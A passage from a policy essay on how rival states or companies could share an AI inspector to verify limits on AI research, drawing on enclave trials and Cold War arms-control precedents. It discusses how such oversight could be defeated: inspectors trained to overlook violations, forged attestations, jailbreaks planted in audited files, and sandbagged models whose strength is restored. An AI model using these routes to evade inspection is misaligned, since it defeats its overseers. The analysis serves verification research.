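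OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts already forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. A shared inspector could come with the same prohibition, and a court could enforce it between companies in the same country. That would reduce the leak fraction without any new technology, although the victim would have to notice the breach and prove it.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models were already on sale and each company used the other's through an interface, so although some safeguards were relaxed, neither learned much that a determined customer could not have found out. Each company also used its own staff and tests, so neither had to trust an inspector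 supplied by the other.

Meanwhile, at the beginning of August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. So two fierce competitors could agree to let one examine the other's product without letting it use the product for everything else. But this arrangement covered public models, and an agreement on automated research would need the same arrangement for unreleased ones.

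Companies can show more to someone who isn't a competitor. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the model's written reasoning, and answered METR's questions about its training. An embedded evaluator would have more access, working inside the company for months with the access of an employee. The evaluator could use the company's best model to search research logs. No model would then pass between competitors, and the evaluator could tell competitors only whether the company was complying.

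Under this arrangement, a competitor that has never seen the model has to trust the evaluator to notice if the company trained the model to overlook violations. Embedded evaluators may later work for someone else, so a company would want them to sign confidentiality agreements and perhaps wait before joining a rival. These commitments protect the company much less if the evaluator comes from another country's government.

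Axios reports that five competing companies, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, have all agreed to let the same US government center test their models before release. The center does not sell AI models, and the government has power over all five companies. This suggests that the companies care at least as much about who runs the inspector as about how capable it is.

Competition law limits what developers could arrange without the government. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar rule. A promise by several developers to hold back stronger models could look like a cartel restricting its output, even if their motive was safety. The inspector could make matters worse if its reports revealed one company's release plans or training spending to another. Companies planning to merge partly solve this problem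 with a "clean team", which is kept apart from the commercial staff, studies both companies' confidential data and passes on only what others may see. An inspector could similarly send its evidence to a regulator and tell the competitors only the verdict. A government could also require the inspection and the limit by law, so that the companies would be obeying an order instead of making a private agreement.

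## Ways to use an inspector without handing it over

To stop each other from exploiting a shared inspector, two companies in the same country can rely on a contract, a court or an evaluator they both trust. Rival states mostly can't, so designs for them use special hardware, strict limits on the inspector's output, or an inspector that isn't worth copying.

### A model as the trusted third party

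Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, propose a "trusted capable model environment". The two sides agree on a model, a prompt, the kind of data each may put in, and a short list of permitted outputs. Each side submits its private data, the model gives one of the permitted outputs, and the system keeps nothing. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted, but the business doesn't want to show the regulator its code. Both approve a prompt, and the model reads the code and the database and can output only "YES" or "NO". In another, research groups submit lists of their current projects and learn only whether they are competing with each other.

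In an AI agreement, the inspector would examine the leader's code and logs and return only "compliant", "violation" or "unclear". The lagging party could learn very little from answers this short, and it wouldn't see the leader's methods.

The arrangement has three requirements. The model must keep nothing from one task to the next. Both sides must be able to confirm that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in use and that the data has no other way out. The model must be honest and good enough at the task. To illustrate the first two, Shumailov and colleagues imagine an open model built into a chip. The two sides X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to empty its memory. In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered all three requirements only partly achievable.

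Honesty is the hardest requirement for a shared inspector to meet. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already vetted the model for backdoors, but that vetting could give the lagging party the weights or training records. An open model would avoid this, but then anyone could search privately for inputs that fool it. Shumailov and colleagues also accept that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because nobody can prove that a model will correctly answer a loosely worded question.

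In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, had to check whether proposed colorings of a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 points gave any two connected points the same color. It was right only 35% of the time. When it accepted a coloring, it was usually right (83%), but it accepted only 14% of the correct ones. Current models are much stronger, so the score no longer matters much. But the model succeeded more often when it wrote a program to do the checking, and that probably still applies to inspections. An inspector should leave exact work, such as adding up chip-hours, to ordinary programs that both sides can read.

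### Secure hardware that hides the weights

The owner of the machine that runs the inspector could copy its weights. Confidential computing is supposed to prevent this. The processor runs a program in a protected area, called an enclave, and encrypts the enclave's memory so that neither the operating system nor the machine's operator can read it. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. The signature depends on secrets the manufacturer put into the chip.

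Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could use this to run a model on someone else's computers:

1. The developer encrypts the weights. Anyone can now store them safely.
2. The computers' owner starts an enclave containing a small loader program, whose source code all parties have read.
3. The enclave sends an attestation to a key server.
4. The key server checks that the program is the approved one, then sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can read.
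5. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model on encrypted questions and returns encrypted answers.

The loader contains no secrets about the model, so letting the lagging party read its code, and even build the program to check that it matches the one in use, would give away nothing important. The lagging party could also confirm that every inspection used the same weights. But an attestation identifies a model without showing whether it is honest, so the lagging party would still have a reason to ask for more access. Hiding the weights also doesn't prevent distillation unless the program around the model limits the questions and answers.

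The parties would have to decide who controls the key that decrypts the inspector's weights. The leader could use it to shut the inspector down during a dispute, while the lagging party could use it to decrypt the weights for itself. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND recommendation to generate the key inside the enclave and never let it out. They also warn that a thief could keep the encrypted weights until someone finds a way to decrypt them. This risk is less serious for an inspector than for most secrets, since a stolen model loses its value within months.

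The greatest weakness is physical access. Confidential computing aims to make an attack not worth the expense, but a state would pay a great deal for a near-frontier model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention cold-boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine and reads what is left in its memory, and attacks in which someone infers secrets from side effects such as timing. In October 2025, university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and recovered secret keys from enclaves on current Intel and AMD processors, including keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. AI chips are another weak point. Shumailov and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 and H200 do not protect the contents of their own memory the way ordinary processors do.

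In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic describes its work on confidential inference as early research and leaves the data center's physical security to its computing suppliers for now. That is reasonable when the supplier is a business partner, but the supplier for a shared inspector could be the rival state.

The leader would therefore want to keep the machine at home. But then the lagging party would have to worry about forged attestations. A leader that had extracted the signing keys could sign a false statement that the approved inspector was running, while running a program that always answered "compliant".

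Software mistakes can also compromise a system built on good hardware. WhatsApp uses enclaves on AMD and Nvidia hardware to run AI features on private messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in that system, eight of them high-severity.

### What the trials have tested

The first test across two organizations took place in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic ran an evaluation in an enclave with Nvidia's H100 chip. They used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and tested it on five rows from a biology dataset.

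Each side first supplied a fake version of its model or data. A researcher wrote the test using the fakes, and both sides read and approved the code. The enclave then loaded the real model and data, ran the test, returned the result and shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time reaching agreement, even though they were all on the same call. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed its main goal because neither side had a real secret to protect.

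A second trial reached that goal in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reported on 27 August that outside evaluators had tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions on topics such as weapons and cyberattacks that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

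The trial with AVERI used a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 70 of these chips just to hold its weights. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* called for significant efficiency improvements before anyone could use such methods on frontier models. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the enclave at less than 5% and think the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review. Both views could be right if the remaining technical problem is connecting many protected chips, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

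The evaluators also had to trust Google more than a rival state would. Trask and colleagues had proposed letting a developer black out sensitive code while the enclave confirmed that the hidden parts used only approved operations, such as adding numbers, that cannot send data out. Google's software contained too many proprietary parts for this to work, so AVERI accepted that the evaluators could not inspect all of it. Google also ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestations.

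Neither trial involved an inspector. A treaty inspection would put one party's secret model in an enclave with the other's secret records. A proof of concept by the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security is closer to this in one respect, because its scenario is leasing a valuable, confidential model to someone the owner doesn't trust. CAISI is due to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

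### A data center that both sides check

If neither side will trust the other with the machine, they could share one. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and secure together, and where neither can see the data.

The leader's ordinary data centers would continue to do its AI work. While they ran, they would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings calculated from the code and data in use. A commitment reveals nothing about the data, but it won't match if the leader later supplies altered data. For an inspection, the leader would send encrypted records to the neutral site. The computers there would check the records against the commitments, run the agreed inspection and release only the result.

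The commitments could come from security features already in some AI chips, or from new devices attached to the network. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that simple network devices could take as little as several months of focused work to develop, while adding new features to AI chips would take years. It concludes that rules about data center computing can't be verified today, but expects that they could be after five years of serious effort.

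Joint guarding makes physical attacks much harder, because one side's technicians would have to open a machine in front of the other's. But it would also put the leader's best inspector and its research records in one building that the rival's staff help to run, so a single break-in could expose both. The host country could also seize the building if the agreement collapsed. Keeping the unencrypted weights only in memory that is erased when the power goes out would reduce that danger. Practical questions remain, and the proposal lists a realistic plan for such a site as a topic for further research.

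### Inspection without a chip that both sides trust

The neutral data center still needs processors that both sides trust, and Cankaya doubts that rivals can ever have them. Researchers have shown, for instance, that someone in a chip factory can sabotage a processor by changing the chemical impurities in its transistors. The layout stays the same, and the change is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

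Cankaya's design therefore gives each side its own machines and makes them check one another. Devices on the cables of the leader's AI servers calculate short fingerprints, or hashes, of all the traffic and send only those to the lagging party. The leader keeps the traffic and recalculates the hashes to confirm that the devices sent nothing more. Later, the lagging party picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.

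That data stays at the leader's site, in a sealed room with at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the leader, one by the lagging party and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the declared computation and runs the inspection software. The verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree. To repeat a computation exactly, the clusters need a record of details such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the servers handled at once, because these affect rounding.

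Both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as a splitter, which copies the light in one glass fiber into two and which anyone can check under a microscope. The leader also retransmits each outgoing message at a slightly random time, so that the lagging party's machine can't hide information in the timing. A copy goes back to that machine to show that the leader changed nothing. A cluster could still leak one bit by disagreeing on purpose, so the parties would have to limit how many disagreements they tolerate.

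Cankaya leaves the choice of inspection software open. A strong AI inspector would have to run on all three clusters, so the leader's weights would be on a machine the lagging party had built, though inside the leader's own guarded building. During inspections of the lagging party, the weights would be in that party's building, which is much riskier. But a weak inspector is enough to audit the lagging party, so the strong one would never have to leave the leader's territory.

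Repeating the computation on three clusters protects against rigged hardware but not a rigged model. If the inspector has learned to overlook certain violations, it will miss them on all three clusters, and the results will still match.

Cankaya proposes zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback. Such a proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs, so the leader could run the inspector alone and prove what its output was. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, proving that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one chip. That might be fast enough for small random samples, but a near-frontier inspector is far larger. Most such proofs also reveal the model's architecture.

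Many of the parts for this design are already on the market, and Cankaya hopes that parties could install the equipment within weeks or months, at less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. But some components haven't been built yet, and people still need to test the full system by trying to defeat it.

### Narrow answers and agreed erasure

The parties can limit what the inspector outputs, whatever hardware they use. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents a system in which an AI auditor reads private files and answers questions about them. A filter blocks every answer except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error". Each answer therefore reveals at most 2 bits, and a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits.

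Rowstron tested the system on the code for 21 published computer science papers. It rejected all 21 mismatched pairs of code and paper. But 18 answers to more subjective questions, such as those about code quality, also changed when the paper was swapped, although the code was the same. Audits with the correct papers took about 20 to 85 minutes each. The auditor used a commercial model over the internet and a simulated enclave, so the trial tested the auditing but not the security of the hardware.

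Stealing the 812 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B at 80 bits a session would take about 81 billion sessions. The limit protects ideas much less, because even ten well-chosen answers could point to the most useful idea on a long list. The treaty should therefore specify the questions, or at least let a joint committee reject those that don't concern compliance.

Rowstron's system can't stop the party under inspection from planting a jailbreak in its files. But that party must commit to the exact contents of every file beforehand, and the system adds everything the auditor reads to a signed record, so even a successful jailbreak would leave evidence. Only the party under inspection can decrypt the detailed record. A court could order a company to decrypt it and hand it over, but no court could easily force a state to do so.

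After an inspection, the leader will want proof that the machines no longer hold its secrets. If the inspector ran on equipment the lagging party controls, the leader will also want proof that the inspector's weights are gone. Asking the owner to delete the files isn't enough, so Cankaya suggests filling the machine's entire memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. A machine that had secretly kept something would have to store part of the random data elsewhere. Reading local memory takes around a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so the answer would come late.

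Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their disks would take hours. He knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's, and disks may have hidden spare capacity. Even a perfect wipe would not remove copies made earlier or answers the lagging party has already saved. Erasure is most useful as a last step after an inspection on guarded premises.

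### An inspector built on an open model

If anyone can already download the inspector's weights, sharing them gives the lagging party nothing new. Both sides can study the model for as long as they like, and an attestation is more useful when everyone can examine the software and weights it identifies. Turning a general model into a good auditor still takes tools, prompts and probably extra training, and if the leader contributes these, it passes on some know-how about testing models. The inspection would still reveal things about the leader's systems.

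However, open models trail the frontier, by an average of four months according to Epoch AI. If the leader kept its best model private for three months, the lag would grow to seven, which is more than the four-month gap that a sound audit allows in the earlier example. An open inspector would be strong enough to match workloads and sort records, but probably not to judge the leader's newest research. The supply of open models could also end if Chinese companies continue to withhold their best models.

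The parties could choose the inspector at random from several open models just before each inspection. This would make it harder for a cheating leader to practice on its own copy, because a disguise would have to fool all of the models.

The best open models are Chinese, so China could trust an inspector built on one fairly easily, while the United States would be letting a Chinese-trained model read its companies' research. If the model ran in a sealed American facility and could give only a few fixed answers, it would have little opportunity to pass on secrets. It might still be too harsh on American companies or too lenient with Chinese ones. But the United States has stronger models it could use to examine the inspector, an advantage China would not have if the inspector were American.

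### Each side brings its own inspector

The lagging party could send its own model into a sealed facility on the leader's premises, where it would read the records and return a short verdict. Most bilateral arms control works this way, with human inspectors. The lagging party would not have to examine a rival's inspector, and it would gain no capability from one. The leader would only need to check the program around the visiting model, review what came out, and confirm that nothing remained afterwards.

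The lagging party would now be the one worried about its weights, because its best private model would be on the leader's soil. If the hardware failed to keep the model secret, the leader would learn exactly how far behind the lagging party was.

The more serious problem is that the lagging party's inspector is the weaker of the two. If the lagging party is nine months behind and the audit can tolerate a gap of only four, its best model is five months too far behind. Repeated audits, human specialists and permission to retrain the leader's models would help somewhat. If the gap is four months or less, using the lagging party's own inspector is probably the best arrangement, because it avoids any transfer of capability from a stronger one.

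Cankaya's sealed room could hold both inspectors, each on its own side's cluster, but the rule for releasing verdicts would have to change. If nothing could leave until the clusters agreed, the leader's inspector could block any accusation by disagreeing. The parties could instead release a one-word verdict from each inspector and send disagreements to a joint human committee. With inspectors of unequal strength, honest disagreements would be common, so the committee would often need to see evidence, which would reveal more of the leader's methods.

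The parties can combine most of these arrangements. The table compares them by how much of each kind of transfer would remain if they worked as designed.

| Arrangement | Transfer through checking the inspector | Transfer through its answers and verdicts | Transfer through what it reveals about the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no memory and fixed outputs | Not reduced, since someone must still vet the model | Very little | Little, though a verdict can still show that something works |
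| Secure hardware | Weights stay hidden, but doubts about honesty create pressure for more access | Not reduced unless the program limits questions and answers | Raw records stay hidden, but findings can still describe methods |
| Jointly checked data center | Weights stay hidden from both sides' staff, with the same doubts about honesty | Depends on the agreed outputs | Only the agreed results leave the site |
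| Cankaya's low-trust design | Weights reach the lagging party's machine, but only inside the leader's building | Very little | Very little, since records stay on the leader's site |
| Narrow answers and erasure | Not reduced | Very little | Little if the treaty fixes the questions, more if the lagging party chooses them |
| Open-weight inspector | None from the weights, some from added tools and training | Almost none beyond what anyone can get from the open model | Not reduced without limits on outputs |
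| Separate national inspectors | None | None from a stronger model | Not reduced without limits on outputs |

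## Cold War precedents for sharing inspection and safety technology

No rivals have tried any of these designs on each other. During and after the Cold War, though, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) considered sharing inspection or safety technology several times. They succeeded with cameras, the idea for a lock, and a cable in a hole beside a bomb, all far simpler than an AI inspector. A plan for an inspecting body that would be more advanced than any country failed within a year.

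### An authority that would lead the world in atomic research

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its government asked five consultants how the world might control them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material.

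*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* doubts that inspection alone could work, because a body that only inspected would struggle to find qualified people and keep their knowledge up to date. The Authority it proposed would therefore do its own research, including research on atomic explosives. The report reasons that only the "best informed agency" could tell dangerous work from harmless work, or be the first to know if a new material could be used in a bomb. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) went further by calling for the Authority to be "the world's leader" in atomic knowledge, with the sole right to do research on atomic explosives.

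The inspector had to be at least as advanced as anyone it inspected, because somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous in a field that keeps changing. In the terms used for AI inspectors, the largest workable gap was therefore zero or less. The same reason would apply to AI research.

The consultants also tried to reduce how much judgement inspectors would need. If the Authority alone could lawfully mine uranium, an inspector who found anyone else's mine would not have to work out what it was for. For the same reason, a ban on all large training runs outside a joint data center would be easier to check than a ban on certain kinds of training.

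Setting up the Authority meant giving away American knowledge. Even pure theory would let a rival rule out unworkable designs, settle others sooner, and do in parallel the steps it would otherwise have taken in sequence. The consultants could not say how much time this would save, but thought it might be nothing significant, or "a year or so". They accepted the risk because they expected the American monopoly to disappear within five to twenty years anyway.

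To limit the loss, the consultants proposed releasing the knowledge in stages. The negotiators would first receive mostly theoretical and descriptive facts, with almost no know-how. This had to be enough for them to understand the proposals and see that the United States was not hiding anything relevant. Once countries had ratified the charter, the Authority would receive everything known about each field as it began work there, starting with raw materials. Knowledge about weapons could wait until the Authority began weapons research. During the transition the United States would still have plants on its territory, so it would be in a strong position if the scheme collapsed. But the consultants also warned that releasing knowledge too cautiously might prevent the Authority from ever coming into being.

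### Why the Soviet Union refused

Baruch added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto for violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after an adequate system of control was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counterproposal. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes it as the same steps in the opposite order, with disarmament first and international control afterwards. The American government feared that without strong verification the Soviet Union could keep developing weapons in secret.

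According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned Baruch's proposal as a device for keeping the American monopoly. In March 1947, Gromyko told the Security Council that the Soviet Union could not count on goodwill from the majority that would run the Authority. So the weaker side rejected an inspector stronger than itself, at least partly because it expected its rival to control the inspector. A party lagging in AI could raise the same objection to an international inspectorate that relied on American models.

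It is hard to know whether better terms would have changed the outcome. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb, and Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Soviet spies were already sending information from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and the Soviet Union gained far more from them than the little it gained from the plan. It tested its first bomb in 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

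A weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), followed in 1957. It inspects nuclear sites but does not own the industry or lead the research. Summerscales notes that all its inspectors train at Los Alamos, on instruments the laboratory often developed itself. The United States can share these skills at little risk because the instruments only identify and measure nuclear material. The larger transfer came from help with civilian nuclear power, which countries received in return for promising not to build weapons. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful assistance and later built bombs.

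The 1946 Authority resembles a strong AI inspector more closely than any camera does, because its staff would have led the world in weapons research and could have designed weapons themselves. But its ability would have been in scientists and large plants, which nobody can copy. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. A country that seized an AI inspector's weights could use the model for its own research the same day, if it had the chips. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons gain little further strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious plateau of this kind. A rival that got a strong AI model a year early could use it to develop the next one, an advantage that getting the bomb early would not have given.

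### Open Skies and an agreed limit on cameras

The closest precedent for an agreed maximum level is the Treaty on Open Skies, which 26 members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed in 1992 to allow observation flights over one another's territory. *The Open Skies Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) gives the resolution limit for each kind of sensor, with smaller numbers meaning sharper pictures.

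| Sensor | Ground resolution |
|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 centimeters |
| Video cameras | 30 centimeters |
| Infrared scanners | 50 centimeters |
| Radar | 3 meters |

At a resolution of 30 centimeters, an analyst can tell a tank from a truck but can't learn much about how the tank works. The Congressional Research Service says the flights provided basic information on military forces, without detailed technical intelligence. The host country also received notice of each flight, which gave it time to suspend a sensitive exercise, but it could not close any part of its territory to the observation plane.

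A camera's resolution depends on its height. A camera that can make out details of 30 centimeters from 2,000 meters up can make out details of about 15 centimeters from 1,000 meters. The members could therefore use good cameras and set a minimum height for each one after test flights. *When better resolution is not good* is a US Air Force paper on holding the sensors to this "treaty resolution".

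The treaty also prevented members from gaining technology by examining the equipment. An older Congressional Research Service report says that the sensors had to use off-the-shelf technology available to all participants. An inspector built on an open-weight AI model would have the same advantage. Countries without their own satellites gained the most from the flights. They could take part in the observation themselves, and any member could request copies of the pictures others took.

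The Open Skies Treaty limited the sharpness of the pictures, but not what analysts did with them afterwards. This led to a dispute when Russia replaced film with digital sensors, which can take more pictures per flight and produce images that are easier to enhance and combine. In 2016, Russia asked to fly digital cameras over the United States. General Vincent Stewart, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the amount of data and the later processing would give Russia a significant advantage. In September 2018, the United States refused to certify a new Russian plane with digital sensors, then agreed later that month.

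Supporters of the treaty could reply that the same limit applied to digital cameras. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that commercial satellite pictures were already sharper, at 25 centimeters. The United States still announced its withdrawal in May 2020. The Moscow Times (2020) reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said at the time that Russia appeared to be using pictures from the treaty flights to help target critical infrastructure with precision weapons. He also complained that Russia was preventing flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic. Russia left the treaty the following year.

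A limit on an AI inspector could lead to a similar dispute. If the parties capped only its score on a benchmark, the lagging party could still gain more than they intended by asking it more questions, giving it better tools or running more copies. The parties would have to limit the inspector's use as well as its capability.

A limit on strength would also be harder to maintain than a minimum height. If the leader trained a strong model to perform at a lower, agreed level and then handed over the weights, the lagging party might restore the model's full ability with a little retraining, as the blue team did in the sandbagging game. A camera that broke the limit would only take sharper pictures, whereas an AI inspector that reads research code could learn to write it.

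The cap on camera resolution worked for as long as it did partly because 30 centimeters was enough to count equipment such as tanks, which did not become harder to count as armies modernized. But the minimum capability an AI inspector needs rises as the leader's models improve, so the parties would have to renegotiate the maximum repeatedly.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In the early 1960s, the United States kept many bombs with allied forces in Europe and worried that someone might use one without permission. President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons in June 1962.

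The American government wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, because an unauthorized Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. That December, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in general terms at a public conference on arms control, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Soviet Union learned how the locks worked in outline and that the United States thought them worth having. Soviet engineers could then design their own locks, so they did not need to trust an American device.

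Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety assistance, *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), explains why sharing the early locks was easier than later attempts. A description may be enough to pass on a simple safety technology. A complex one depends on practical knowledge that engineers usually learn by working together, so both governments have to trust their experts to cooperate without giving away secrets. The early locks were fairly simple, but later ones were deep inside the warhead and closely tied to its design, so it would have been difficult to help another country install them without discussing how warheads work.

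The United States refused when China asked for help with the locks in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, it also decided against giving them to Pakistan. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons, according to a 2007 report in The New York Times. A lagging party would have much the same fear about a backdoor in a rival's AI inspector.

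Despite this refusal, the United States and China cooperated on some nuclear work. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that they began working together on civilian nuclear research, reactors and safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. China had started late in all these fields and wanted to learn from the United States, which led in each. The US weapons laboratories' exchanges with their Chinese counterparts ended in the late 1990s, as American politicians accused China of stealing warhead designs. The United States had been willing to teach its rival for years, but only in areas it could separate from weapons.

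RAND draws two lessons from the locks for AI. The United States may again have an interest in making a competitor safer, and contact between experts can be critical to cooperation later. But RAND also warns that help with safety could advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that discussing risk management or incident reporting may be safer than discussing technical matters. That suggestion is in some tension with the second lesson, because engineers who never discuss technical matters will have less of the shared experience they would need to build something together in an emergency.

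The case is also less encouraging for a shared inspector than for other safety measures. A lock helps the state that installs it control its own weapons, so that state has a strong reason to make it work, whereas an inspector reports to the other side. The Soviet Union could use the idea of a lock without American equipment, but a lagging party that knew exactly what an AI inspector should do might still be unable to train one. The owner of an AI inspector could also retrain it to design a better AI, while a lock can't be adapted to design a better warhead.

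### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced a research program, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative, to develop defenses against nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union feared that a country with a working defense could attack first and survive the response. Reagan answered that the United States would share the defense. In July 1986, he proposed to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that a country should have to offer a plan for sharing the benefits of such a defense and eliminating ballistic missiles before deploying it.

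When Reagan repeated the offer at their summit in Reykjavik that October, Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously because the United States would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy equipment. He said sharing missile defense would be "a second American revolution". The leaders discussed eliminating most or all of their nuclear weapons, but failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on the defenses to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

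The two sides never got as far as setting a maximum level for the shared technology, and the Soviet Union gained nothing from the offer. Chinese officials could just as easily make Gorbachev's argument today, asking why a country that restricts their access to chips would keep a promise to share one of its best AI models.

There was strong opposition in the United States too. Walter Mondale, who ran against Reagan in 1984, argued in a televised debate that missile defense would involve the country's most advanced computers and engineering, which it had long tried to keep from the Soviet Union. That objection is even stronger for an AI inspector, which could do a much wider range of other work.

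Sharing might also have weakened the defense. A country that knew how the system distinguished warheads from decoys could have built better decoys, just as a party with a copy of an AI inspector could practice hiding forbidden projects from it. Reagan's proposal to share the "benefits" might have avoided this if it meant protecting the Soviet Union without giving it the designs, but the Soviet Union would then have depended on every later American president to keep protecting it. Sealed use of an AI inspector similarly aims to let a party benefit from the inspector without getting a copy of it.

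The comparison fails partly because missile defense needed satellites, radars and interceptors that would have taken years to build even with complete plans, whereas model weights can be used as soon as someone loads them onto enough chips. A model that can inspect AI research may also be able to help with the next generation of models, while an interceptor has only one purpose. An AI inspector would be an easier offer to judge, though, because rival governments could test it on invented cases before deciding. The two leaders were arguing about a system that did not exist.

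### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union verified a limit on nuclear tests without relying on each other's equipment. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it. The American government doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side took its own equipment to the other's test site and measured an explosion there, first in Nevada on 17 August and then at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

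The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable, and instruments recorded how quickly the undamaged part became shorter. A larger explosion pushes the shock wave further in the same time. For part of its journey, a useful approximation is

$$R \propto W^{0.175}\,t^{0.475}$$

where $R$ is the distance the shock wave has traveled, $W$ is the size of the explosion and $t$ is the time since it began. Doubling the size of the explosion increases the distance at a given moment by about 13%. The measurement has to be precise, because a 1% error in the distance causes an error of nearly 6% in the estimated size. But specialists on both sides understood the physics and could check the calculation themselves.

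The cable could also reveal something about the weapon's design, because equipment that close to a bomb might pick up electrical signals from the first moments of the explosion. Engineers therefore developed ways to block those signals while letting the timing data through, much as an information barrier hides the details of a radiation measurement.

Each side gained experience with the method and saw the other's test site up close, but neither had to hand over its measuring equipment. The countries signed detailed verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The experiment also brought their weapons scientists together. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian laboratories worked together to protect nuclear material, which fits Ding's argument that experts need to know one another before they can share anything complex.

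In AI, the equivalent would be for each side to bring its own inspector. That suited nuclear tests because a more advanced bomb's shock wave is no harder to time, so the less advanced side's equipment could measure either country's explosions. The same approach should work for counting chips or measuring a data center's electricity use. However, the lagging side's own model may be too weak to judge AI research. A stronger model could do it, but unlike a cable that times shock waves, it could also help with the research it was inspecting.

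## Whether strengthening the lagging party is a harm

A leader that shares a strong inspector gives up part of its advantage, but that doesn't necessarily leave the world worse off. The transfer makes the world somewhat less safe if a large lead allows the leader to be careful. It could do some good if such a lead mainly frightens the lagging party, or leaves one country with too much power.

### The case for protecting the lead

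In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic argues that a close race would pressure companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and make both governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It argues that a large American lead would give democracies time to set rules and more leverage over Beijing. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

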